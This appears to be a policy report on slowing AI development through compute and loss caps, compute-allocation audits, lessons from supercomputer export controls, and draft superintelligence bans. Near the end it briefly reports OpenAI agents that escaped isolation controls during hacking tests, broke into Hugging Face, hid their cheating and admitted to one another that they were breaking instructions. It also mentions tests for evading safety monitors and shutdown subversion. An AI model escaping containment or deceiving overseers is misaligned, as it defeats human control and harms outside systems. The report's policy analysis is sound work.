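OpenAI's models illustrate the point about reinforcement learning. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had losses of about 0.90, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. A ban on models with losses below 0.89 would therefore have forbidden GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

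Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, took 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted a line that predicts a model's capability score from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. If the same ratio held for the leading companies, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that it would hold, and there is good reason to expect a smaller slowdown, because the developers of the open models could also work on pretraining, while developers under a cap would put all their effort into other improvements. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also mentions Anthropic's worry that companies would spend the time looking for better training methods.

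Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, similarly argue that unused discoveries could leak, or let a company catch up very quickly once the limit was relaxed. They think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. They also note that a company could cheat with a model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model gives zero probability to any token containing Z, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but subtler ones might look like honest changes, such as a new way of dividing text into tokens or training the model to predict several tokens at a time. Even so, they favour the proposal, because some delay is better than none and companies could tighten the standard later.

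Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different data and in different units, so for now only the shapes of their curves can be compared. A regulator could fix this by testing models on its own secret collection of text, using a score that does not depend on how each model divides words into tokens. Ivanov used a score of that kind and got much the same results for web pages, code and other text.

Kaplan would replace the single cap with several measurements. According to Faisal, these are a capability score for the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research, all verified by outside auditors inside the companies. The plan's main advantage over Pachocki's is that it accounts for reinforcement learning. But two of the three measurements are tests, so they require a working model and are reliable only if the model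 performs as well as it can. A company could use them to decide whether to train its next model, but they would be less useful to a legislature that wanted to stop the first dangerous model.

### How a company divides its computing power

A limit on loss or training compute restricts individual models. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) instead proposes limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes to capabilities research, the work that produces those models.

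Under one scheme, a company logs every job on its chips, recording the hours used, the chip type, the person or account responsible and, depending on the job, the model and data. It converts the hours into a common unit such as H100 hours. It sorts the jobs, partly with AI and partly by hand, into those that advance capabilities and those that don't, and estimates how much of its hardware stood idle. Every two weeks or so, the company publishes the totals and describes perhaps thirty projects that it classified as not advancing capabilities, chosen at random with larger projects more likely to be picked. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

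In Dean and Larsen's illustration, a company with no limit spends about two thirds of its compute on advancing capabilities and a fifth on serving customers. Under a limit, capabilities work falls to 20 per cent and serving customers rises to 51 per cent. Companies would still earn money from their chips, so they might accept this more readily than an order to switch them off. In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. They doubt that this would be enough to prevent an AI takeover and would use the year to set up something more durable.

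Dean and Larsen concede that determined cheating could defeat the basic version of their audit. They argue that further measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried hard to mislead auditors. If that means 6 per cent of all the company's compute, a company that reported 15 per cent might be using 21 per cent, two fifths more than the cap allowed. The figure comes from reasoning about possible attacks, not from a trial audit, so a legislature should treat it as a target.

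They worry most that people will use computing power outside the audited company or label capabilities research as something else. Executives might lie, or staff might conspire without their knowledge. Under some customers' contracts, the company keeps no record of their conversations, so auditors would have no transcripts of that work to examine. A cap on the share of computing power spent on capabilities research also does not limit the total, so a company that doubled its chips could double that research and still comply.

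Confidentiality would make checking harder. In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR inside access to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes the main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. A government auditor bound by secrecy rules could see everything, but the public would have to trust the result. Anthropic is willing to disclose some information, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting three things, including compute allocation.

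A cap on capabilities work depends on how that work is defined. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that would make a cap really slow AI progress, even if companies relabelled their projects to avoid it, and that reasonable experts would apply in the same way. Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet these criteria, but it would leave no exemption for safety research or for serving customers. Westover and Sheffield want to allow companies to serve customers because this spreads access to the models and knowledge of what they can do.

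They therefore exempt some kinds of work but resolve doubtful cases against the company, since wrongly counting harmless work is a less serious mistake than missing work that speeds up AI. They would consider dropping the exemptions for narrow safety work and product development if these proved too hard to judge. They also pay little attention to activities that use hardly any computing, which is sensible for a rule about compute but leaves out a researcher who tests an important idea with very little computing.

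Training compute and the size of the computer are the most practical starting points for a law that must apply before a model exists, because officials can check both in advance at a reasonable cost. The law could then use capability tests and loss to cover models that a compute threshold had missed. A cap on capabilities research is more useful for slowing a few known companies than for finding an unknown one.

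| Measure | What it catches | What it misses | Cost to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Very large training runs, before they start | Distillation, heavy inference, efficient small models, and reinforcement learning unless the law counts it | Low to moderate: compare the developer's plans with chip records |
| Size of computer | Any use of a large collection of chips | Long runs on smaller machines, runs across several sites, and the difference between harmful and harmless use | Low for large sites: count the chips |
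| Tested capability | Dangerous abilities, however the model acquired them | Systems that do not exist yet, and abilities that assessors fail to bring out | High: experts must design new tests and repeat them |
| Pretraining loss | Better pretraining, whether from more compute or better methods | Gains from reinforcement learning and inference, and deliberately poor scores | Moderate: secret test text, access to the pretrained model and skilled auditors |
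| Share spent on capabilities research | Experiments and training of every kind, while they happen | Growth in total compute, chips outside the company, mislabelled projects and cheap discoveries | Very high: constant logging and auditors with inside access |

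## Setting the number and revising it

Laws and draft treaties set limits on training compute ranging from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP. The range is wide partly because the consequences of exceeding a limit differ. A company that exceeds California's limit has to publish some documents and report certain incidents, whereas the draft treaties would forbid anyone to train a model above their upper limits.

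### The limits so far

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed two limits on training compute. Above 10^21 FLOP, developers would have to follow regulations such as security requirements, risk assessments and outside audits. Above 10^24 FLOP, each country would ban anyone, including its armed forces, from developing, possessing or using a system. The higher limit would have outlawed GPT-4, which was released earlier that year and took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, by Epoch AI's estimate.

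The MIRI draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the same upper limit but applies it only to new training, so people could keep using existing models. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

Existing legal limits are higher, and exceeding them triggers duties instead of a ban. Under the European Union's AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them with fines was scheduled to begin in August 2026. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as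 posing systemic risk.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the California Department of Technology. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York has adopted the same 10^26 figure in a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

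| Rule | Limit in FLOP | What happens above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's treaty | 10^21 | Regulation and audits | Proposal |
| | 10^24 | Ban on developing, possessing or using the system | |
| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | 10^22 | Approval and monitoring | Proposal |
| | 10^24 | Ban on new training | |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notification, testing and incident reports | In force |
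| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Published safety documents and incident reports | In force |
| New York | 10^26 | Similar to California | Takes effect January 2027 |

These limits don't all count the same operations. Miotti's treaty defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers now do most of the multiplication in training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but much faster to compute with. A developer could therefore argue that most of its arithmetic didn't count. California avoids this problem by counting "integer or floating-point operations" without specifying a precision.

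### Why MIRI's line is below existing models

The figure of 10^26 first appeared in an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. No known model had used that much compute, so the order affected nobody at first and served as a warning threshold for the next generation. The MIRI team set its threshold below the compute that existing models had used. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so the treaty would forbid training either of them again, although the team does not consider them dangerous in the relevant sense.

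MIRI explained this choice in a separate post. Nobody knows how much training compute superintelligence would take. Researchers can predict a model's loss from its compute, but only while methods and data stay the same, and they would still have to work out which abilities go with that loss. The best models may also already be close to having dangerous abilities. Companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models would substantially help novices make biological or chemical weapons, and AI seemed to be speeding up AI research. MIRI compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake.

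The analogy supports a low limit, but it doesn't favour 10^24 over 10^23 or 3 × 10^24. MIRI admits that the number is a gamble and says it would accept a different one. A higher limit would block fewer useful AI systems and be easier to enforce, since inspectors will notice a run on 100,000 chips much more easily than one on 1,000. MIRI says it gave ease of enforcement little weight. It estimates that sixteen H100s, the largest group of chips that the treaty would leave unmonitored, would take 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. That is about right if the chips use 8-bit numbers and run at half their rated speed. In a 16-bit format at 40 per cent of the rated speed, they would take about five years.

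One commenter on the post pointed out that regulators don't regard models of this size as frontier models, and suspected that governments had chosen their thresholds for political feasibility. That is probably true of the higher thresholds. A limit that nobody has exceeded is also easier to agree on, whereas a 10^24 limit would stop work already under way at many companies.

MIRI also wanted a margin for delay, because it expected methods to improve in the year or two between publication and the treaty taking effect. Much of that margin may already be gone. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three to six each year, a training run of 10^24 FLOP in November 2026 achieves what 3 to 6 × 10^24 would have achieved when the draft came out. That is roughly the level of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, the models the limit was meant to stay below.

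### How a fixed limit weakens

The estimates of threefold and sixfold come from two studies of algorithmic progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 to model how a language model's loss depended on its size, data and date. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, which is close to a threefold fall each year, though the plausible range was wide, at 5 to 14 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) combined many capability tests into one scale and estimated that the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

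To hold capability constant, a regulator would have to cut the limit at the same rate:

limit after n years = starting limit ÷ r^n

where r is the yearly fall in the compute needed. From a starting limit of 10^24 FLOP, this gives:

| Years after the start | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^21 |
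| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 1.3 × 10^20 |

The ban's threshold would drop below MIRI's monitoring line of 10^22 FLOP after about four years at the slower rate and two and a half at the faster one, so the monitoring line would have to fall as well. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed could perform 4.1 × 10^21 FLOP in about a week, and 1.3 × 10^20 in under six hours. Reproducing the smallest GPT-2 with Karpathy's nanoGPT, a well-known teaching exercise, takes roughly 2 × 10^20 FLOP and would be illegal under the limit at the bottom right of the table.

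No government could enforce that limit with methods like those it would use for large data centres. Another commenter on MIRI's post thought that 10^20 FLOP might be enough for superintelligence, and concluded that any plan should avoid having to enforce such a limit.

The lower figures in the table are also the least certain. The two rates give figures that differ by a factor of two after one year and by a factor of 32 after five. Both studies mostly measured progress among models that were large for their time, and the same improvements may do less for small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested important innovations in small training runs and surveyed the literature for others. Together these explained less than a 100-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, while the earlier work implied a 22,000-fold gain over the same period. Much of the rest came from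 the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, whose advantage over its predecessor grows with scale. If this pattern holds, the compute needed for a dangerous model won't keep falling at the same rate towards 10^20, and a regulator could cut the limit more slowly as it got lower. But AI that speeds up AI research could push the rate above both estimates.

A government could also try to slow the decay. The MIRI draft would restrict research into better methods, and MIRI expects inspectors of runs above 10^22 FLOP to allow only methods that existed before the treaty. If this worked, 10^24 could remain the limit for a long time. Miotti's treaty has no such restriction and relies on lowering the limit. A country therefore has to choose between controlling research, which is more intrusive, and accepting a limit that falls until it reaches ordinary equipment.

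### Anthropic's disclosure

In December 2026, Kaplan revealed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). A colleague at Anthropic confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

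When California passed SB 53, the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned that growing investment could push more and more developers over the law's compute threshold. That may still happen, but a year later some of the most capable models in the world were below it.

Anthropic said that most of its models were below 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's SB 53, but the immediate legal effect is limited. A single model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer, so Anthropic would keep its company-wide duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, if even one model qualified. California also requires a report on each new frontier model at or before its release, as the National Law Review explains, but not on models that used less compute. Anthropic could therefore release a model at the frontier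 of ability without being legally required to report on it. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it probably still covers many of these models.

The disclosure matters more for a future ban. A limit of 10^26 FLOP would have stopped few of Anthropic's releases in 2026, however capable they were. BackslashN called the news very bad for international agreements that depend on verifying compute, because groups might soon build dangerous models with much less hardware than inspectors watch for. Vladimir Nesov, who writes often about the scale of AI training, replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. Nesov guessed that Anthropic's largest models had used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer methods could reproduce one of them with about 10^26. Even that smaller run would take 4,000 H100s about two years, or 100,000 H100s a month. The disclosure therefore weakens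 the case for a limit at 10^26 much more than for one at 10^24.

### Supercomputer exports

The United States has already spent decades revising a legal limit on computing power. During the Cold War and afterwards, it restricted exports of fast computers that could help other countries design nuclear weapons or break codes. From the early 1990s officials measured speed in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. The score for one processor was

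MTOPS = R × (1/3 + L/96)

where R is the number of operations per second, in millions, and L is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A processor that did a billion operations a second on 64-bit numbers scored 1,000, and one that did a billion on 32-bit numbers scored 667. If a machine had several identical processors sharing one memory, each processor after the first added 75 per cent of its own score, because processors that work together lose some time to coordination.

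In early 1994 the government raised its definition of a supercomputer from 195 MTOPS to 1,500. The next year President Clinton sorted countries into four groups. Close allies could buy almost anything, and a few countries such as Iran and North Korea could buy almost nothing. The disputes were mainly about one group of about fifty countries, including China, Russia, India and Pakistan. Exporters needed a licence to sell these countries a computer above the following limits.

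| Announced | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The military limit rose 95-fold in a little over six years, roughly doubling each year. Officials kept it the same for almost four years, then had to change it five times in thirty months because ordinary computers kept reaching it. In August 1999 Apple introduced the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer whose faster versions scored above 2,000 MTOPS. Apple advertised this by showing tanks around the machine and boasting that the government classed it as a weapon.

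Clinton had already announced a higher limit when the G4 appeared. But exporters also had to notify the government before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to these countries, and Congress had given itself 180 days to review any change to that threshold. It did not rise to 6,500 MTOPS until January 2000. Later that year Congress cut the review period to 60 days.

The measure also became outdated. Buyers could link many ordinary computers, each below the limit. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in December 2000 that the control system was ineffective, partly for this reason. In 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, which counted only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more, in trillions per second. Officials multiplied the count by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one operation to many numbers at once,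 and by 0.3 for others. The first limit was 0.75, which a machine with non-vector processors reached at 2.5 trillion operations a second. By 2018 the limit had risen to 29.

The 2006 measure counts 64-bit operations, which suited its purpose because scientists need that precision to simulate an explosion. It suits AI less well because models can be trained with 16-bit numbers, on which an H100 performs about fifteen times as many operations a second as on 64-bit ones. Using the measure to restrict AI would have encouraged manufacturers to reduce their chips' 64-bit performance, which would hinder physics simulations without slowing the training of models.

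### Chips that fit under the rule

When the United States restricted AI chip exports to China in October 2022, it introduced a score that multiplied a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it processed. A chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds, with a score of 4,992 and a data rate of exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

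Nvidia responded within weeks with the A800, which was just as fast at arithmetic but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. The H800, a similarly limited version of the H100, followed in 2023. These chips were legal to sell and still very good for training. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, the model on which it built DeepSeek-R1.

In October 2023 the government dropped the test of data exchange. It kept the limit of 4,800 and added lower limits for data-centre chips, based partly on a chip's performance relative to its area, so that companies could not avoid the rule by selling more small chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368, just below one of the new limits, 2,400. The H20 was far slower than the H100 at arithmetic but had faster memory, which matters more for much of inference. Nvidia also made a Chinese version of the RTX 4090, a graphics card for computer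 games. The original scored about 5,300, and the Chinese version, the 4090 D, scored about 4,700.

These redesigns were legal, and the rules still had some effect, since the H20 was much worse for training than the chip it replaced. But each time, Nvidia kept its chips as useful as it could in ways the rule did not measure, and the government took a year to close the first gap. A limit on training compute would give developers the same incentive to stay just under it and improve their models by other means. A regulator should therefore set the limit based on the best model that somebody could build just under it. That model will be better than those built with the same amount of compute today, when developers have no reason to economise. This is another argument for MIRI's margin. Monitoring a range below the ban also helps, because officials can see what developers are doing there before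 deciding whether to change the rule.

### Export limits rose, and a safety limit would have to fall

American officials raised the supercomputer limits because the controls were meant to preserve an advantage over other countries. Once China could buy an equally fast computer elsewhere, or build one from ordinary parts, refusing to sell it American computers hurt American companies without protecting that advantage. An export limit must therefore stay near the best technology that rivals cannot easily get, and it rises as that technology improves. The AI chip limits have begun to move in this direction too. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security agreed to consider licences for sales to China of chips that score up to 21,000, more than four times the original limit.

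In the 1990s officials could respond to cheaper hardware by giving up control of it. Cheaper hardware is not a reason to raise a limit meant to prevent dangerous AI, because a model that could escape human control does not become safer when more people can build it. As chips get cheaper, more groups can afford a given amount of compute, and better methods reduce the amount they need. Officials enforcing a safety limit would therefore have to control more hardware every year.

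Lowering a safety limit would also be harder politically than raising the MTOPS limit. Each MTOPS increase freed some companies from paperwork, and computer makers lobbied for it. Lowering a safety limit would instead bring companies and universities that had been working legally under the rules, and many of them would object. Officials might also take longer to notice that a safety limit was out of date. Apple complained publicly about an outdated export limit, so officials soon knew about it. Developers have no reason to complain about an outdated safety limit, because it lets them build more capable models without permission, so the first sign of trouble might be an accident.

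### Who should be able to change it

If the compute needed for a capability falls threefold a year, it halves every seven and a half months, and if it falls sixfold, it halves in less than five. An annual review followed by a year of legislation would therefore leave a fixed limit between 9 and 36 times too high by the time it changed.

California has roughly that procedure. The Department of Technology must review the definition of a frontier model every year, but the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee notes that the department can only advise the legislature. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027. The state had considered faster procedures. *SB 1047*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required an agency to update the definition by regulation every year, and the July 2025 version of SB 53 gave the Attorney General a similar power.

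Events have since put pressure on the state to act faster. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how, during tests of hacking ability in 2026, the company's models got past controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. State officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises recommendations the state published in November, which include powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. These powers would let officials act on a dangerous model without waiting for the legislature to revise a number.

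The European Commission can already change the EU's 10^25 limit, and the AI Act requires it to take better algorithms and more efficient hardware into account. The European Parliament or the member states' governments can block a change within three months, or six if they ask for more time. Under Miotti's treaty, countries would meet at least once a year to review the upper limit until they had created an agency to adjust both limits. Scher and colleagues put the United States and China in charge of an executive council, partly because a treaty is easier to change when few parties have to agree. This arrangement allows fast changes but works only if the two countries cooperate.

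Officials with the power to change the limit might raise it under pressure from industry or a new president. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order, including its reporting threshold of 10^26, on his first day in office in January 2025. Officials could also lower the limit too soon. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a general dilemma in which governments may lock in ineffective rules by acting early or leave people exposed to serious harm by waiting. Training runs may last months and cost a great deal, so a company also needs to know before starting one whether that run will still be legal when it finishes.

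Writing a schedule of yearly cuts into the law would address several of these problems. Developers would know the limit in advance, and it would fall even if the legislature did nothing. An agency could make a cut earlier if it saw evidence of faster progress, or postpone one by publishing evidence that progress had slowed. Only the legislature could raise the limit. The starting rate would still be a guess. A threefold cut each year is defensible for a first schedule because it is the lower of the two estimates and the agency could speed it up, but a legislature more worried about missing a dangerous model than about stopping harmless ones would choose sixfold.

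Each cut in the compute limit should apply only to training runs that start after it. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP using 2023 methods is less capable than one trained with the same amount using 2026 methods, so it does not become more dangerous when the limit falls. Miotti's treaty bans possession as well as development, so unless it accounted for the training date, every cut would outlaw old models that people had already copied onto their own machines.

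## Writing the ban or the licence

After a legislature has chosen a measure and a threshold, a drafter has to write a law that a court can apply. The drafter must define the restricted thing and the forbidden act, decide what an accused person must have intended or known, and settle the exemptions, regulator, penalty and end date. Four texts from 2025 and 2026 differ widely on these points.

The most severe of the four texts is a British draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. ControlAI, a group that campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, wrote it with the help of a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg (*UK ASI Draft Bill*). The other three are American. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026)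 in March of that year, after announcing it with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) in September 2025.

### Defining superintelligence

Sanders and Casar published a summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, three weeks before the bill. It defined superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covered AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the American government.

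The bill itself seems narrower than the summary. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes it as covering systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Under the summary's wording, a system only had to match people, so a model that equalled a competent adult at a wide range of office work could have been illegal.

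Both versions leave a court to decide which humans to compare the system with. A model might beat the average adult at nearly every written task and still lose to the best specialists at many of them. The court would also need a list of tasks. A list of mostly examination questions would favour the model much more than a list of long, unsupervised projects.

ControlAI's draft defines a superintelligent system as AI that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The definition makes no comparison with human intelligence. It covers the loss of control that worries supporters of a ban, and it excludes a model that is brilliant at mathematics but poses no threat.

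The British definition is still hard to apply. It joins the four authorities with "and", so a defence lawyer could argue that a system has to be able to defeat all of them. Nobody could safely test whether a system can defeat an army, so the prosecution would have to rely on experts' predictions. The definition may also cover weapons that are dangerous without being generally intelligent. The draft counts a system as AI if it can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify, so a self-adapting computer worm that could disable police and intelligence networks might qualify. The draft binds the Crown and has no exemption for the armed forces, so the British government could not build such a worm either.

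### Forbidding the steps towards it

A law that banned only finished superintelligence would come too late, so the drafters restrict earlier steps as well.

Sanders and Casar would immediately pause work on any system trained with 10^25 or more operations, as Stan reports. They also treat certain abilities as warnings. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. The sponsors' accounts differ on what happens to a model with such abilities. Casar told reporters that the bill bans these systems. In the summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting a shutdown command, which suggests that a developer could fix the model and keep it. A company would need to know whether having such a model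 is a crime or whether it only has to remove the dangerous capabilities.

ControlAI's draft divides the earlier steps into resources, skills and accelerants. A resource is a measurable input to superintelligence. Compute, meaning capacity on chips designed or set up mainly for AI work, is the only one the Home Secretary must list. The Home Secretary would designate the main suppliers, and each would have to keep a register of who used its chips, how much they used and, as far as the supplier knew, for what. The draft sets no threshold in FLOP.

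The skills are hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology such as biological weapons. Each counts only if the system can exercise it without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against improving these skills, including filtering their training data and ensuring that reinforcement learning did not reward the skills. An accelerant is a research goal that would make superintelligence much more likely or feasible. The draft names one, automated AI research, and makes it a crime to work on that goal intentionally, whether or not the work succeeds.

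It would be difficult to make a better general-purpose model without improving any of the listed skills. A model that gets better at programming usually gets better at finding security flaws, and finding flaws to fix them takes much the same ability as finding them to break in. The drafters anticipated this and extended their precautions to other abilities that are likely to produce "transferable gains" in the listed skills. Read strictly, this could hold most general-purpose AI close to its present level, well short of anything that could defeat an army. Supporters may consider that a reasonable margin, but Parliament would be voting for a much broader restriction than the bill's title suggests.

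S. 2938 would leave development legal, but developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to submit them to a federal testing programme and could not deploy a system unless they complied. The data centre bill would regulate buildings rather than models.

### What the accused must have intended or known

Few people would be guilty of intending to build a machine that could overpower the British state, since companies say they want to build something useful and safe. ControlAI's draft therefore also makes it a crime to act with "reckless disregard" for the risk of developing superintelligence or helping others develop it.

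A prosecutor would have to show a substantial risk, and that the accused either failed to consider it properly or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would have stopped. The draft presumes a substantial risk if the work led to a material improvement in one of the listed skills. If the accused also broke the rules on precautions in a way connected with the risk, a court would treat that as proof of recklessness unless there was evidence to the contrary.

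Since a House of Lords decision in 2003, English courts have generally required proof that defendants knew about a risk before finding them reckless. Under ControlAI's wording, someone who never thought about the risk could still be guilty. One argument for this wording is that otherwise a company could protect itself by not running the tests that would reveal the danger, but it sets a low standard for an offence that carries a life sentence.

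The draft also bars people accused of intentional development from arguing that they hoped to produce benefits, followed a voluntary code of practice, or did the work as part of research with another purpose. An individual who was partly responsible for a company's offence is also guilty unless they can show that they did not intend to take part, could not reasonably have known what the work was, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. A junior engineer might be able to show this, but a research director probably could not.

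The Home Secretary would have six months to set up protection for whistle-blowers and a scheme for companies that report their own accidents. Companies could count on leniency under the scheme only if they had taken the required precautions.

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* relies much less on state of mind. It proposes making developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence strictly liable for the harm they cause, so victims would not have to prove fault and courts would not have to determine what a developer knew. Executives could be personally liable too. Liability works only if somebody survives to sue, so Aguirre combines it with a cap on computing.

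### Asking permission first

Under a licensing law, a developer learns in advance whether it may build a system, and officials can refuse permission without proving that the system would be superintelligent.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would become a licensing law once its pause ends. Any company that builds or sells advanced AI would then need a charter from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, Stan reports. According to Roll Call, companies would have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. The permanent ban on superintelligence would remain in force.

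In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group that closed in 2025, published a fuller licensing scheme in a model bill called the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill sorted AI systems by how much concern they raised, using training compute among other signs, and required permits for the more worrying ones. Developers of narrow tools such as fraud detectors could fill in a short form and continue their work. The form is a sensible answer to overreach, because it takes harmless developers little effort and creates a record that officials can check for lies.

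Aguirre would put an absolute ceiling above the licensing system. *Keep the Future Human*, published in March 2025, suggested 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP/s for running a model, which is the rated speed of about 100,000 H100s. Below the ceiling, regulators would ask for stronger evidence of safety as systems became more capable. If algorithmic progress since then has been threefold to sixfold a year, the training ceiling in December 2026 is effectively about 7 to 23 times as high as when Aguirre proposed it. By available estimates, no Claude model from 2026 came near the ceiling.

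Under a licensing system, the regulator faces the hardest question, which is what evidence would justify approval. If no such evidence exists, an honest regulator would refuse every application for a sufficiently capable system, and the licence would amount to a ban. A regulator under pressure to approve something might instead accept whatever tests were available. The advantage of a licence over a flat ban is that the regulator can change its answer as safety research improves, without a new law.

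### Three test cases

Applying the four texts to particular computers and models shows their differences most clearly. The first example is a leading AI model of 2026 that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a plausible figure given that Anthropic has put most of its 2026 models below 10^26. The second is a model with 1 billion weights that a university group trains on 100 billion tokens. By the usual formula, this requires 6 × 10^20 FLOP, which eight H100s can do in about two days. The third is a new supercomputer that forecasts the weather by simulating the physics of the atmosphere, draws more than 20 megawatts and has liquid cooling.

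| Text | Leading AI model | University training run | Weather supercomputer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's draft | Probably illegal to develop in Britain | Legal with precautions, unless AI directs the research | Legal, perhaps with a duty to keep a register |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Paused, then needs a charter | Legal | Legal |
| Data centre moratorium | Legal in an existing data centre | Almost certainly legal | Illegal to build |
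| S. 2938 | Legal, with no federal test | Legal | Legal |

Sanders and Casar's threshold of 10^25 covers the leading model, while S. 2938 misses it by a factor of two. The model might also count as superintelligence outright. Its developer could argue that skilled people still do many tasks better, and that argument could well succeed under the bill as introduced. The argument would be weaker if deceiving humans were enough for a ban. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes how the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their instructions. A strict regulator could conclude that the most capable models already have a forbidden characteristic.

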